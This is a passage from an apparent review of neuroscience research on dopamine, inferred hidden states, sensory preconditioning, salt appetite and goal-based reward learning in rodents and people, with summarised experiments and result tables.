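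After training, the researchers froze all the connections. The simulated mouse still adapted to each new block, because rewards changed the activity circulating in the cortical network, and this activity worked as a belief. Across twelve runs, a reward at one port raised that port's value and lowered the other's.

The simulation also explains why the timing of the artificial burst mattered. A positive error strengthens the mouse's tendency to repeat its last action when it is in the same situation again. Just after the first choice, that action is going left or right, so the mouse tends to repeat its choice. At the outcome, the action is poking the upper port when it is lit, and strengthening that tendency doesn't affect whether the mouse goes left or right on the next trial.

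The null result applies to mice that already knew the task well. They had trained for four to six weeks, first with reward ports that always gave water and only towards the end with changing odds. By the time of the experiment they had learned that one variable governed both ports, and the result does not show whether dopamine helped them learn this. It also leaves open whether mice learn values from dopamine errors. In the simulation, these errors trained the basal ganglia network through many small changes, each of which might be too small to alter the next choice. The cortical half of the simulation is still a hypothesis, because the experimenters recorded dopamine but not cortical activity.

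### Telling belief from clever bookkeeping

A mouse could imitate inference with a more elaborate way of storing values, such as raising the other port's value whenever it lowered the value of the port it had just tried. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared several such schemes with Bayesian models. They trained five mice on a fast two-armed bandit task, in which one side port gave water 75 per cent of the time and the other never did. After the mouse had earned between 7 and 23 rewards, the ports swapped roles without warning.

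The baseline model stores one value for each port and updates only the value of the port the mouse chose. The table shows how much better or worse the other models did than the baseline. The score for choices accounts for the number of parameters in each model. The score for dopamine measures how well the model's prediction errors predicted dopamine responses that the researchers had kept out of the fitting. Higher is better in both columns. One model is missing because it does not produce a prediction error.

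| What the model adds to the baseline | Choices | Dopamine at the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the value of the other port in the opposite direction | 362 | −19 |
| Forgets the value of the port not chosen | 646 | 19 |
| Adjusts its learning rate to recent surprise | 656 | 20 |
| Adjusts its learning rate for failures to expected and unexpected uncertainty | 678 | 23 |
| Infers which port is good and learns values for each case | 531 | 81 |
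| Infers which port is good, with no learning of values | 537 | 119 |

The elaborate value-storing models scored highest on choices, although with only five mice their lead over the Bayesian models was not statistically significant. The Bayesian models scored clearly higher on dopamine. Much of this difference came from trials that followed several rewards in a row at the same port, when the dopamine response to another reward became smaller but did not disappear. A model that learns fast enough to keep up with the swaps soon predicts the next reward with near certainty, so its prediction error shrinks towards zero, whereas a model that allows for a possible swap always has some error left.

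Qü and colleagues could not distinguish between the two Bayesian models. The model without value learning does not use a prediction error, so they had to calculate one, as the reward minus the expected reward, to compare the model with the dopamine recordings. A dopamine signal could therefore look just like a prediction error even if the animal's choices depended on inference alone. This agrees with the null result in the two-step task.

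### The hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex

The brain must represent its belief about the current state somewhere. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* examined the ventral part of the hippocampus, a structure long associated with memory and maps of space. Mice chose between two levers, one of which gave sugar water 70 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the levers swapped probabilities without warning. A model that infers the hidden state described the mice's choices better than one that stores a value for each lever, by every measure the experimenters used, including how often the mice switched levers after different sequences of wins and losses.

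They then destroyed excitatory neurons in the ventral hippocampus on both sides of the brain in trained mice. These mice chose less like the inference model and more like the value-storing one, especially around reversals. Mice with damage on only one side behaved normally, but dopamine release on that side almost completely lost the signs of inference. This loss was therefore not just a result of changed behaviour.

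The experimenters recorded 592 hippocampal neurons in three undamaged mice. About 30 per cent of them distinguished the two contexts, "right lever good" and "left lever good". But a neuron could appear to do this while responding only to one combination, such as a press of the right lever when it was good. To check, the experimenters trained a decoder, a program that infers the context from neural activity, on trials in which the mouse pressed the good lever, and tested it on trials in which the mouse pressed the bad one. The decoder still identified the context well above chance. The neural activity in each context therefore had something in common across different actions, as expected if it represents the context itself.

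The orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus seem to contribute different things. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) recorded dopamine neurons in rats that smelled an odour and then went to a well on the left or right. The size or delay of the reward at each well changed between blocks of trials. In five control rats, many dopamine neurons fired more when a reward was unexpected and less when an expected reward did not come, and both responses faded as the block went on. In nine rats with hippocampal damage on the recorded side, these changes largely disappeared. Only 5 of 66 neurons responded significantly more to unexpected rewards, compared with 13 of 44 in the controls. But the neurons' responses to the odours were almost normal and still followed the changing values.

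The damage removes surprise at the reward but leaves the odour responses intact, which seems odd. Zhang and colleagues first tried to explain this with a simple list of ten states, such as "left odour" and "right well", but it wrongly predicted a strong response the first time a second drop of reward arrived. They then gave the model a separate set of states for each kind of block and represented the damage as uncertainty about which block the rat was in. When an unexpected reward arrives, a rat with this uncertainty can quickly switch its belief to a block in which that reward is normal, so little prediction error remains. On the next trial, the new belief gives the odour its new value.

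The same model could reproduce the effects of damage to other areas in earlier experiments. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex resembled an inability to tell the left and right wells apart within a trial, and damage to the ventral striatum resembled a loss of information about timing. The hippocampus would then supply the wider context, and the orbitofrontal cortex would distinguish states within it that look alike. This is a more specific role than supplying the list of states, which Starkweather and colleagues had suggested when they silenced the medial prefrontal cortex. However, Zhang and colleagues built the second model after the first had failed on the same recordings. The hippocampal damage was also partial, so other areas may have made up for some of the loss.

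### When does a surprise create a new state?

In all these tasks the experimenters decided how many hidden states there were. An animal has to find this out, and whenever something unexpected happens, it could either revise what it believes about a familiar state or conclude that it is in a new one. Theories of latent-cause inference treat this as a further problem for Bayes' rule. A latent cause is a hidden state that explains why certain events tend to occur together. The learner compares the causes it already knows, plus one it has never met before:

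P(cause | event) ∝ P(event | cause) × P(cause)

Suppose a tone has nearly always come with a shock, so under the familiar cause the chance of no shock is only 5 per cent. The learner knows nothing about a new cause, so it assumes that a new cause would bring a shock half the time. Before the tone, it gives the familiar cause a probability of 0.9 and a new cause 0.1. If the tone sounds and no shock comes, the learner multiplies each cause's probability by the chance of no shock under that cause. This gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the familiar cause and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for a new one, so a new cause is now slightly more likely, at 53 per cent. If the tone had earlier brought a shock only 60 per cent of the time, the products would have been 0.36 and 0.05, and the probability of a new cause would have been 12 per cent.

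According to *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017), this inference determines which memory an animal changes. The animal modifies the old memory if it attributes the new event to the familiar cause, and forms a new memory if it infers a new cause. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues, 2025) explains that both can happen together because the learner updates each cause in proportion to its probability, much as the belief-state rule divides an error among states.

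The theory was partly a response to a problem with extinction, in which an experimenter repeatedly presents a feared tone without the shock. The animal's fear declines, but it often returns after some weeks (spontaneous recovery), in a different place (renewal) or after a shock on its own (reinstatement). The Rescorla-Wagner model cannot easily explain this, because in that model each tone without a shock should weaken the single association between tone and shock. If the animal instead infers a new, safe state, the value of the old, dangerous state barely changes, and the fear returns whenever the animal believes it is in the old state again.

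Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested whether smaller surprises would lead rats to revise the old state. Rats first heard three tones, each ending in a shock. The next day they heard 24 more tones. One group received no shocks, a second received five that became less frequent, and a third received five that became more frequent. No group received shocks during the last nine tones. The experimenters measured fear as the percentage of the tone that the rats spent freezing. They tested the rats again after 30 days in one experiment, and after two unannounced shocks in another experiment with different rats.

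| Shocks during extinction | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction (other rats) | After two unannounced shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Less and less frequent | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| More and more frequent | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

Fear returned least in the rats whose shocks had gradually become rarer. The number of shocks can't explain this, because the group with increasingly frequent shocks received just as many. The difference after 30 days was fairly small, and arose partly because the gradual group's freezing fell after extinction had ended. The result after the unannounced shocks was much clearer.

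Berwian and colleagues apply the same idea to exposure therapy, in which people repeatedly face something they fear in safe conditions. Someone who was once bullied might meet a friendly stranger near the clinic, conclude only that people near the clinic are safe, and still fear strangers elsewhere. One influential approach to therapy tries to maximize the difference between what the client fears and what happens. According to latent-cause theory, this may encourage the client to create a new safe state, which then has to be strong and general enough to compete with the old one. Smaller surprises could change the old state itself. Berwian and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test before anyone changes the treatment.

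Some evidence that the brain forms new states comes from rats that seem unable to form them. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which rats learned to fear a sound and then went through rapid extinction. Normal adults became afraid again when they returned to the place where they had received the shocks. Adults with hippocampal damage did not, and neither did young rats. Perhaps these animals revised the one state they had instead of forming a new one, so no separate dangerous state remained. These experiments are more direct evidence about learning states than the effects of damage in mice that have already mastered a task.

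Other theories explain the return of fear without new hidden states. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) describes models in which the surroundings become a safety signal during extinction. The absence of a shock is then no longer surprising, so the tone never completely loses its association with danger. Spontaneous recovery happens because the safety signal fades with time.

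The strongest challenge comes from the group that proposed ANCCR, a theory in which animals learn by looking back from rewards. In ANCCR, the lasting memory of a cue is the share of rewards that the cue came before. The animal updates this share only when a reward arrives, so a cue without a reward cannot change it. The share rises if the cue came before that reward and falls if it did not. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mice that had learned to expect sugar half the time after either of two tones, A and B.

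Some mice then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped licking. Others heard tone A without sugar, mixed with trials in which tone B still brought sugar. Both groups then went through ordinary extinction of both tones before sugar became available again. The mice that had heard tone A alone relearned its link to sugar within a few trials, so their memory of it must have survived. The mice with mixed trials relearned the link no faster than they had first learned it, and 40 per cent of them never did.

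One latent-cause model can explain this result. The rewarded trials with tone B make the session resemble the original training, so the mouse revises the old state. The researchers therefore gave another group five daily sessions of tone A alone, followed by sessions with only tone B and its sugar. A mouse that inferred a new state in the first five sessions should have kept its original memory of tone A, because tone A never occurred in the later sessions. But these mice also relearned tone A slowly. Latent-cause theorists might reply that a cause predicts cues as well as rewards, so many rewarded trials without tone A could weaken tone A's link to the old state. They would still have to show that such a model fits all the groups.

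Dopamine at the outcome did matter in these experiments. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each sugar reward that followed tone B, the animals still remembered tone A. This is compatible with the null result of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, who measured the effect on the next choice in a familiar task. A dopamine signal could leave that choice unchanged and still affect what an animal remembers days later.

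Jeong and colleagues also respond to Qian and colleagues, whose mice behaved in ways that ANCCR could not reproduce. Jeong and colleagues make the theory fit this behaviour by assuming that cues leading to the same reward partly share one memory. The assumption is plausible, and separate evidence supports this kind of sharing. But ANCCR's inventors had criticised belief-state theorists for making similar adjustments to their lists of states.

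### Does dopamine teach the model as well?

In the simulation by Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, the cortex learns states by predicting observations, whether or not they relate to reward. States can also emerge from predicting reward alone. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to predict future reward and found activity that resembled Bayesian beliefs, as Qian and colleagues later did in their own task. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* (2025) extends this to a task in which a network must decide when to act. It also warns about such findings, because researchers can decode beliefs even from untrained networks in value-prediction tasks.

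Experiments on animals can distinguish these proposals because animals also learn about events that have never led to reward. A learner that only predicts reward has no reason to learn that a tone comes before a click if neither has ever led to reward. A procedure called sensory preconditioning shows that rats do learn such relationships. A rat first experiences cue A followed by cue B, with no reward. Later, B alone is followed by food. When A is then presented again, the rat looks for food, although food has never followed A. The rat must have learned that A leads to B before B predicted food.

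In 2017 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues tested whether dopamine takes part in this learning by combining sensory preconditioning with blocking. Rats first learned that one neutral cue led to another. The experimenters then presented a new cue together with the first, again followed by the second. The rats learned little about the new cue, which suggests that learning about neutral events also depends on prediction errors. When the experimenters activated dopamine neurons as the second cue began, the rats learned that the new cue led to the second. In a separate experiment, suppressing these neurons during the transition between two cues prevented rats from learning that one led to the other.

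*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments, some with reward and some without, that tested whether an artificial burst of dopamine could have produced these results by making the new cue attractive in itself. In each, activating dopamine neurons strengthened the association between a cue and whatever came after it, but the cue did not acquire value of its own.

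Activation might also have made the rats more attentive, or enabled learning in general, without acting as an error signal. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how dopamine naturally responds when no reward is involved. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in 14 rats during sensory preconditioning. The rats experienced cue A followed by B, and C followed by D, without reward. At first, all four cues evoked a burst of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The bursts shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine signalled only novelty. But the responses to B and D, which the rats could now predict, fell faster and further than the responses to A and C (p = 0.0006). Responses in the dorsomedial striatum changed similarly but more slowly.

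Two smaller groups helped rule out other explanations. With five rats, the experimenters reversed the order of each pair, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D recovered immediately, although the rats had heard these cues just as often as before. With another six rats, they swapped the second cues, so that A led to D and C led to B. The rats could still expect a second cue, but not the one they now heard. Dopamine rose again, this time over one to three seconds, so the response depended on which cue the rats expected.

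The results of the later stages were less clear. After B was paired with food, the six control rats looked for food more during A than during C, so they had connected A with B. Yet their dopamine responses to A and C did not differ, although an earlier study had found that dopamine neurons fired more to A. In eight other rats, Costa and colleagues inactivated the lateral orbitofrontal cortex for this test. These rats did not look for food more during A than during C. Their dopamine response to A was smaller than in the controls, but their responses to the other cues did not differ significantly from the controls'. The orbitofrontal cortex thus seems to contribute specifically to the response to A, even though the control rats' dopamine responses did not distinguish A from C.

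In *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, Howard and Kahnt (2018) found related evidence in people. They scanned 23 hungry volunteers who learned which symbols led to which food odours. Sometimes a sweet odour unexpectedly replaced a savoury one that the volunteer liked equally, or the reverse. Activity in the midbrain, where dopamine neurons are located, increased when this happened. People with larger responses also showed a larger change in the orbitofrontal activity pattern that represented the expected odour (r = 0.48). Brain scans cannot show that dopamine neurons produced the midbrain activity, but the result fits the rat experiments. It also contrasts with the 1997 recordings, in which apple and juice evoked the same burst.

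A single burst of dopamine is probably not enough to teach a whole model. The simulated cortex of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues corrects its expectation of each possible observation separately when it makes a wrong prediction. Costa and colleagues measured dopamine responses that rise when an unexpected cue appears, but the rise does not specify which cue appeared or which one the rat had expected. Other parts of the brain would have to supply that information, and dopamine might control how much they learn.

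The evidence for learning without reward would be misleading if activating dopamine neurons only made the rats more attentive and the neurons' natural responses only reflected novelty. In that case, the cortex would need some other signal to correct its predictions, and dopamine would train only values and actions. An animal without dopamine error signals throughout its training could still learn that one hidden variable governed two ports, but it would not learn to prefer one state to the other.

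If the strict division in the simulation is wrong and dopamine also teaches the model, the same animal might never learn the hidden variable. Its motivations could then not be about that variable, however much reward it received. Dopamine would thus help determine what an animal can want, as well as changing what it does want. The null result is compatible with this, because the mice in that experiment had already learned the structure of the task. A more direct test would suppress dopamine responses while mice were first learning that structure, then let dopamine return to normal and check whether a reward at the upper port still reduced the response to the lower one.

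## Do animals and people want what they infer, or only what they have experienced?

A world model matters for motivation only if it changes what an animal tries to get. A dopamine response to an inferred value does not by itself show such a change. *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* (Dudman) reports that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of a reward can be enough to make animals start and keep seeking the reward, but stimulating them in place of a cue does not have this effect. Answering the question therefore requires measuring behaviour as well as recording neurons, and using a cue whose value the animal could only have inferred.

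### A sound that never came before food

Sensory preconditioning, in which a rat learns that sound A leads to sound B before B ever comes with food, provides such a cue.

A has no cached value, because B was still worthless when it followed A. But a rat with a world model can infer a value for A. Suppose the food has raised the value of B to 1. If the rat thinks A leads to B with probability 0.9, and γ is 0.9, then the next time it hears A, it can calculate a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The onset of A should then produce a positive prediction error, even though nothing good has ever followed A.

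Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, looked for this error in 14 rats. Over two days, the rats heard sound A followed by sound B twelve times, and a control pair, C followed by D, equally often. Over the next several days, B came with flavoured milk and D with nothing. In the final test, the rats heard A and C six times each, without milk, and spent more time with their heads in the food cup during A than during C.

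The experimenters recorded 102 neurons in the ventral tegmental area during this test. They classified 52 as probable dopamine neurons because they responded to B with the short burst that earlier work had linked to dopamine cells. Both A and C evoked clear bursts, perhaps because the rats had not heard either sound for days. But the burst was significantly larger for A than for C (p < 0.001), and novelty cannot explain this difference, since the rats had heard both sounds equally often. Neurons that distinguished B from D more strongly also tended to distinguish A from C more strongly (correlation 0.63). Sadacca and colleagues conclude that dopamine neurons signal inferred and cached value in the same way. But part of the correlation could arise because some neurons respond more strongly than others to any sound that matters.

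A could still gain cached value if B reminded the rat of A while it drank the milk, because the remembered A might then become linked to the milk directly. Sadacca and colleagues designed the training to make this unlikely. A always came before B, and animals are poor at learning to think back from a later event to an earlier one. The rats also heard B without A three times as often as they had heard the two together, which should have weakened any reminder. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex during the final test provides better evidence against this explanation, because it disrupts the response to A but not to B, and such inactivation usually doesn't affect directly learned responses.

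The dopamine result is less secure than the behavioural result. Costa and colleagues found no difference in dopamine release between A and C in their control rats. They suggest that processes within the striatum can alter dopamine release independently of the neurons' firing, or that the neurons recorded in 2016 sent their signals to other regions. With only six control rats, their experiment could also have missed a small difference.

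### Rats use the sound but do not work for it

If A has value, a rat should work to hear it. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, gave 22 rats the same kind of training, with sugar pellets as the food. They then removed the food port and added two levers. One lever produced two seconds of A, and the other produced two seconds of C. The rats made few presses and showed no preference. In the next session the levers produced B and D, and the same rats pressed more for B. The experimenters then put the food port back and played the sounds without levers. The rats spent more time in the port during A than during C, so they had learned that A was connected with food.

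To test whether A was one step too far from the food for rats to press for it, Sharpe and colleagues trained 15 other rats with the same two phases in the opposite order. These rats first learned that B came with food and then heard A followed by B, a procedure known as second-order conditioning. They did press for A, even though it was just as far from food as before. This time, B already had value when it followed A. With a value of 1 for B, the step from A to B produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, which gives A a cached value.

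| Sound | What the rat experienced | Goes to the food port | Presses a lever to hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B with food | Yes | Yes |
| A, second-order conditioning | B with food, then A followed by B | Yes | Yes |
| A, sensory preconditioning | A followed by B, then B with food | Yes | No |

These results are compatible with a larger dopamine response to A if A is informative but not wanted. Someone who hears an oven timer goes to the kitchen because they want the food, but would not press a button just to hear the timer. Similarly, the rat seems to go to the port because it expects food through B and wants the food now. According to the review *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, animals stop responding to the preconditioned cue if the food loses its value, or if the second cue appears without food until it no longer predicts any.

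However, this is a problem for the theory that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. If the burst at the onset of A were an ordinary error of this kind, it should strengthen whatever the rat had just done, including pressing a lever that turned A on. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that the burst may instead signal an error about sensory events or about which state the rat is in. This would fit the dopamine responses that Costa and colleagues found when neutral sounds arrived unexpectedly, long before any food. Even after the artificial bursts in Sharpe and colleagues' 2020 experiments, rats pressed the lever for A as rarely as control rats did.

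The title *Preconditioned cues have no value* claims more than the experiment shows. The lever test is very good at detecting cached value, because rats will press for a cue that once came with food even after the food has become worthless to them. It is much worse at detecting inferred value. The food port was gone, and neither B nor food ever followed the two seconds of A, so a rat that worked out the consequences of pressing from an accurate world model would have had little reason to press. The rats pressed for B under the same conditions, but B had a cached value that did not depend on such reasoning. The absence of cached value in A is well supported, but Sharpe and colleagues treat the complete absence of value as speculation because of earlier evidence that inferred value can sometimes support lever pressing.

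### When a disgusting taste becomes attractive

The food in these experiments was always good, and the rats only had to infer that it was coming. A harder test is whether an animal can want something it has only ever experienced as bad. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt.

Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, a 9 per cent salt solution would flow into their mouths through a tube. The solution was about three times as concentrated as seawater, and the rats gaped and shook their heads at it. A second lever was followed by sugar solution and a third by nothing. The rats did not have to press any of the levers. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the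 opposite wall.

After at least fifty pairings of each kind, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe salt deficiency. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so none had ever been in this state. The next day the levers appeared again, but no solution followed. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted salt in the new state, so they could not have learned that it was now pleasant. The sugar lever was about as attractive as before, and the rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

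Later that day the experimenters gave the rats the salty solution, and the rats now licked their lips and paws as they would for sugar. Some days later, when their salt balance was normal again, the lever attracted them much less. They had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime, so this change did not require new experience either.

An agent with only cached values could not behave like this. Its stored value for the lever would be negative, and the value would rise only gradually, over repeated trials in which the lever led to salt that now tasted good. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the attraction of a cue depends on both what the animal has learned and its present state:

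W(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

W(s) is how much the animal wants the cue, r is the learned value of what the cue predicts, and κ depends on the state of the body and brain. When the state is the same as in training, κ is 1, log κ is 0, and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose r is −2 and nothing of value follows. If a salt deficiency raises κ to 50, log κ is about 3.9 and W(s) for the lever rises from −2 to 1.9. The effect of the state has to be added here, because multiplying −2 by a positive number cannot make it positive.

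This formula describes the change more than it explains it, because the experiment did not measure κ separately from the behaviour. The formula also doesn't specify which cues the increase in κ applies to. If κ rose for every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too. The increase must apply only to cues for salt, so the rat must have stored that the lever predicted salt, as well as how unpleasant the salt was. Robinson and Berridge agree that the change requires a memory of the salty sensation, separate from any memory of its value. The rats' knowledge that salt would now be good seems to be innate, which leaves open how an innate need gets connected to the right learned cue.

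In earlier experiments, rats with a new salt deficiency failed to choose actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt while deficient. In other experiments, salt-deficient rats did seek salt without that experience. They pressed more on a lever that had a distinctive association with salt, and drank more of an almond or banana solution that had once contained it. Robinson and Berridge think this is because a distinctive cue can itself become attractive, whereas an animal that remembers only its actions and their results will rely on how good those results were. If they are right, a newly deficient rat can be attracted to a cue for salt before it can use its new need to plan how to get salt.

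### Does dopamine produce the new want?

Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. The salt lever and the salt deficiency together increased Fos by more than 450 per cent in the ventral tegmental area and by about 1,700 per cent in part of the nucleus accumbens. The deficiency alone had smaller effects in fewer places. This suggests that the circuit containing the dopamine neurons is involved. But Fos builds up slowly, so it can't show whether dopamine neurons fired when the lever first appeared.

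Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine release directly and found that salt deficiency immediately changed the response to salt itself, without any experience of salt in that state. But a cue for salt evoked dopamine only after rats had extensive experience of salt while it was good to them. After that, the cue evoked dopamine only when the rats were deficient in salt. The two experiments used different procedures, but together they suggest that a salt cue can attract a rat before it evokes the usual burst of dopamine in the accumbens.

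A drug experiment in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* supports the same conclusion. Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt, although inactivating the whole nucleus accumbens reduced their motivation for it. Dopamine still follows the need closely once salt is in the mouth. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) infused salt solution into the mouths of salt-deficient rats until some were sated. The dopamine response dropped sharply just before the rats' behaviour towards the salt changed. This would be expected if dopamine helped to sustain the behaviour, but it could also happen if a third process ended both.

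Experimenters can also do the opposite and make a good reward less valuable. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) trained eight hungry rats to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. At first the rats had no overall preference. On some days the experimenters gave them free access to one of the rewards for an hour before the session, and the rats then preferred the other one.

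Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens changed too. On a few trials, the rats received a different reward from the one they expected. An unexpected pellet increased dopamine if the rat had filled up on sugar solution, but not if it had filled up on pellets. The reverse was true for unexpected sugar solution. The same reward therefore produced a different prediction error depending on what the rat currently needed.

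The first trial matters most for inferred wanting, because the rat had not yet tasted either reward in its new state. The cues for both levers evoked less dopamine than on the previous day, and the decrease was no greater for the reward the rat was tired of, which looks like a general loss of interest. But a few seconds later, once the levers had come out and the rat was pressing and waiting, dopamine was lower for the unwanted reward than for the other (p = 0.012). Within the first fifth of the session, the cues themselves evoked different amounts of dopamine. So some of the adjustment came from the rat's knowledge of what each lever produced, and the rest seems to have needed experience. When the rats were hungry again at the next ordinary session, the old responses returned at once.

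*Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* reports a quicker change. In 14 rats, the dopamine response to a food cue fell after a 30-minute meal, even though the experimenters tested the cue without food. The experiment used only one kind of food cue, so the drop could reflect a general loss of interest, like the one Papageorgiou and colleagues saw on the first trial.

Papageorgiou and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between the size of a rat's dopamine response to the cues and how strongly that rat preferred one reward over the other. The average response changed in the expected direction, but one could not infer an individual rat's preference from its dopamine response.

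### Could a well-organised store of values do the same?

An instant change of preference looks like the work of a world model: the animal imagines the outcome and asks how good it would be now. A simpler mechanism can produce the same behaviour. In the model that *Reward Bases* proposes, the animal stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights them by its present needs:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

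Each V is a cached value for one type of reward, learned from its own prediction error, and each weight m depends on the state of the body. Suppose a lever has a stored value of 1 for food and 0 for sugar. If a large meal lowers the weight for food from 1 to 0.2, the lever's value immediately falls to 0.2, without the rat having to think through what will happen when it presses. Similarly, a salt lever might have a stored value of 1 for salt, with a weight of −1 in a healthy rat and 2 in a deficient one. The lever's value then rises from −1 to 2 as soon as the weight changes.

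Unlike standard temporal-difference learning, the model can reproduce much of what Papageorgiou and colleagues recorded. It still involves some knowledge of the world, because an animal with a separate store for salt has in effect learned that the lever predicts salt. But it needs no chain of inference, and it works only for types of reward that the animal has a store for.

A model that only reweights stored values can't explain sensory preconditioning. Sound A never preceded any reward, so all of its stored values are 0 and stay 0 under any weights. The rat has to combine two things it learned at different times. In the salt experiment, what a rat wants changes without new experience, while in sensory preconditioning, what it expects depends on a chain of events. A rat would show both at once if it worked for a preconditioned cue for salt on the first day it ever needed salt.

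### Goals that exist only by instruction

Evolution has prepared rats to value food, sugar and salt. People also work for outcomes that evolution did not prepare them to value, such as a correct answer or a finished crossword. *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an outcome could act as a reward merely because someone had just adopted it as a goal. The goals were abstract fractal images that each participant saw only once, so they could not have acquired value from earlier rewards. Participants still learned which actions to choose when these images were the only sign of success. Brain scans showed signals in dopaminergic circuits like those that familiar rewards produce. Activity in prefrontal areas that support deliberate control seemed to influence these signals.

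In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) investigated the downsides of this flexibility. In each block of trials, participants had to learn which of three keys was correct for each of six pictures, each shown twelve times. In some blocks, a correct response earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled the goal and the other the non-goal, and a correct response produced the goal image. Participants also had to press a separate key to collect a good outcome, which let the experimenters check that they knew which image was the goal.

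In the first experiment, with 54 participants, people learned from goal images but less well than from points. Even when a block had only one goal image, their accuracy was between 3 and 10 percentage points lower. It fell further as the number of different goal images in the block rose from one to four. Participants collected goal images about as accurately as points, so forgetting the goal does not explain the difference. A learning model fitted their choices best when each kind of block had its own learning rate. Seeing a goal image therefore seems to have changed people's estimates of the actions' value less than seeing a point did.

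Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold the goal in working memory, which leaves less capacity for learning. With practice, they may replace the list of goals with a simple rule stored in long-term memory. To test this, Molinaro and Collins gave 51 people blocks with four goal figures and four non-goal figures. In some blocks, a single feature separated the goals from the non-goals. For example, every goal figure might be filled in. In others, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. Learning was 3 to 13 percentage points more accurate with the simple rule, although the goals appeared equally often in both kinds of block.

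Four further experiments fill in the account.

- When the goal image changed on every trial, people could still learn from it, but less well than from points. This closely replicates the earlier work of McDougle and colleagues.
- When the same goals stayed in use throughout, people eventually learned from them about as efficiently as from points. They also came to prefer the goal images to the non-goal images, having had no preference at the start.
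- Showing each goal more often within a block did not help by itself.
- Learning suffered when an image was the goal on some trials and the non-goal on others.

People's preference for the goal images grew. The images began only as signs of success, but people came to like them to some degree for their own sake, as if repeated use had given the images a cached value. The comparison with the rats of Sharpe and colleagues is imperfect, but the preconditioned sound was also a sign of something else, and it never came directly before anything the rats already valued.

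Brain signals can follow a person's current aim even when it conflicts with ordinary reward. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, asked people to pick sometimes the best and sometimes the worst of several options. In most earlier experiments people were supposed to choose the best option, so nobody could tell whether a brain signal reflected an option's reward or how well it fitted the aim. In this study, when people had to find the worst option, their choices and brain activity depended mainly on how well each option fitted that aim. The researchers also found signals of expected reward, which they could separate from the signals related to the aim.

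Participants in the goal-image experiments may have wanted to do well in the task all along, and used the image only to tell whether they had. On this reading, the fractal was no more a reward in itself than "+1" is. A single instruction was still enough to make an arbitrary image good news, but what people wanted could have been success, approval or an end to the session. The experiments show that a concept can determine which events act as rewards, but not that people care about the concept for its own sake.

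### Three claims about wanting

Three claims run together easily in this field, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

The claim with the strongest support is that **animals predict value from inferred states**. Mice change their expectations when they infer that a reward is no longer coming or that a different port has become the rewarding one, and their dopamine prediction errors change accordingly. In sensory preconditioning, animals also predict reward from cues that have never preceded it, although the neural evidence there is weaker than the behavioural evidence because the firing of dopamine neurons doesn't match the release of dopamine. An animal that predicts value this way may still want only food and water, and use inference only to predict them better.

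**Animals recompute what they want from a model when their needs change.** The salt experiment is good evidence that a rat can come to want something it has only known as disgusting, because it remembers what a cue predicts and its body now needs that thing. The evidence is mixed for the stronger claim that rats work out the value of outcomes several steps ahead and plan accordingly. Separate stores of value for each type of reward could explain most of the instant changes in wanting, and salt-deficient rats have sometimes failed to choose the right action until they tasted the salt again. How far dopamine causes these changes is also unclear.

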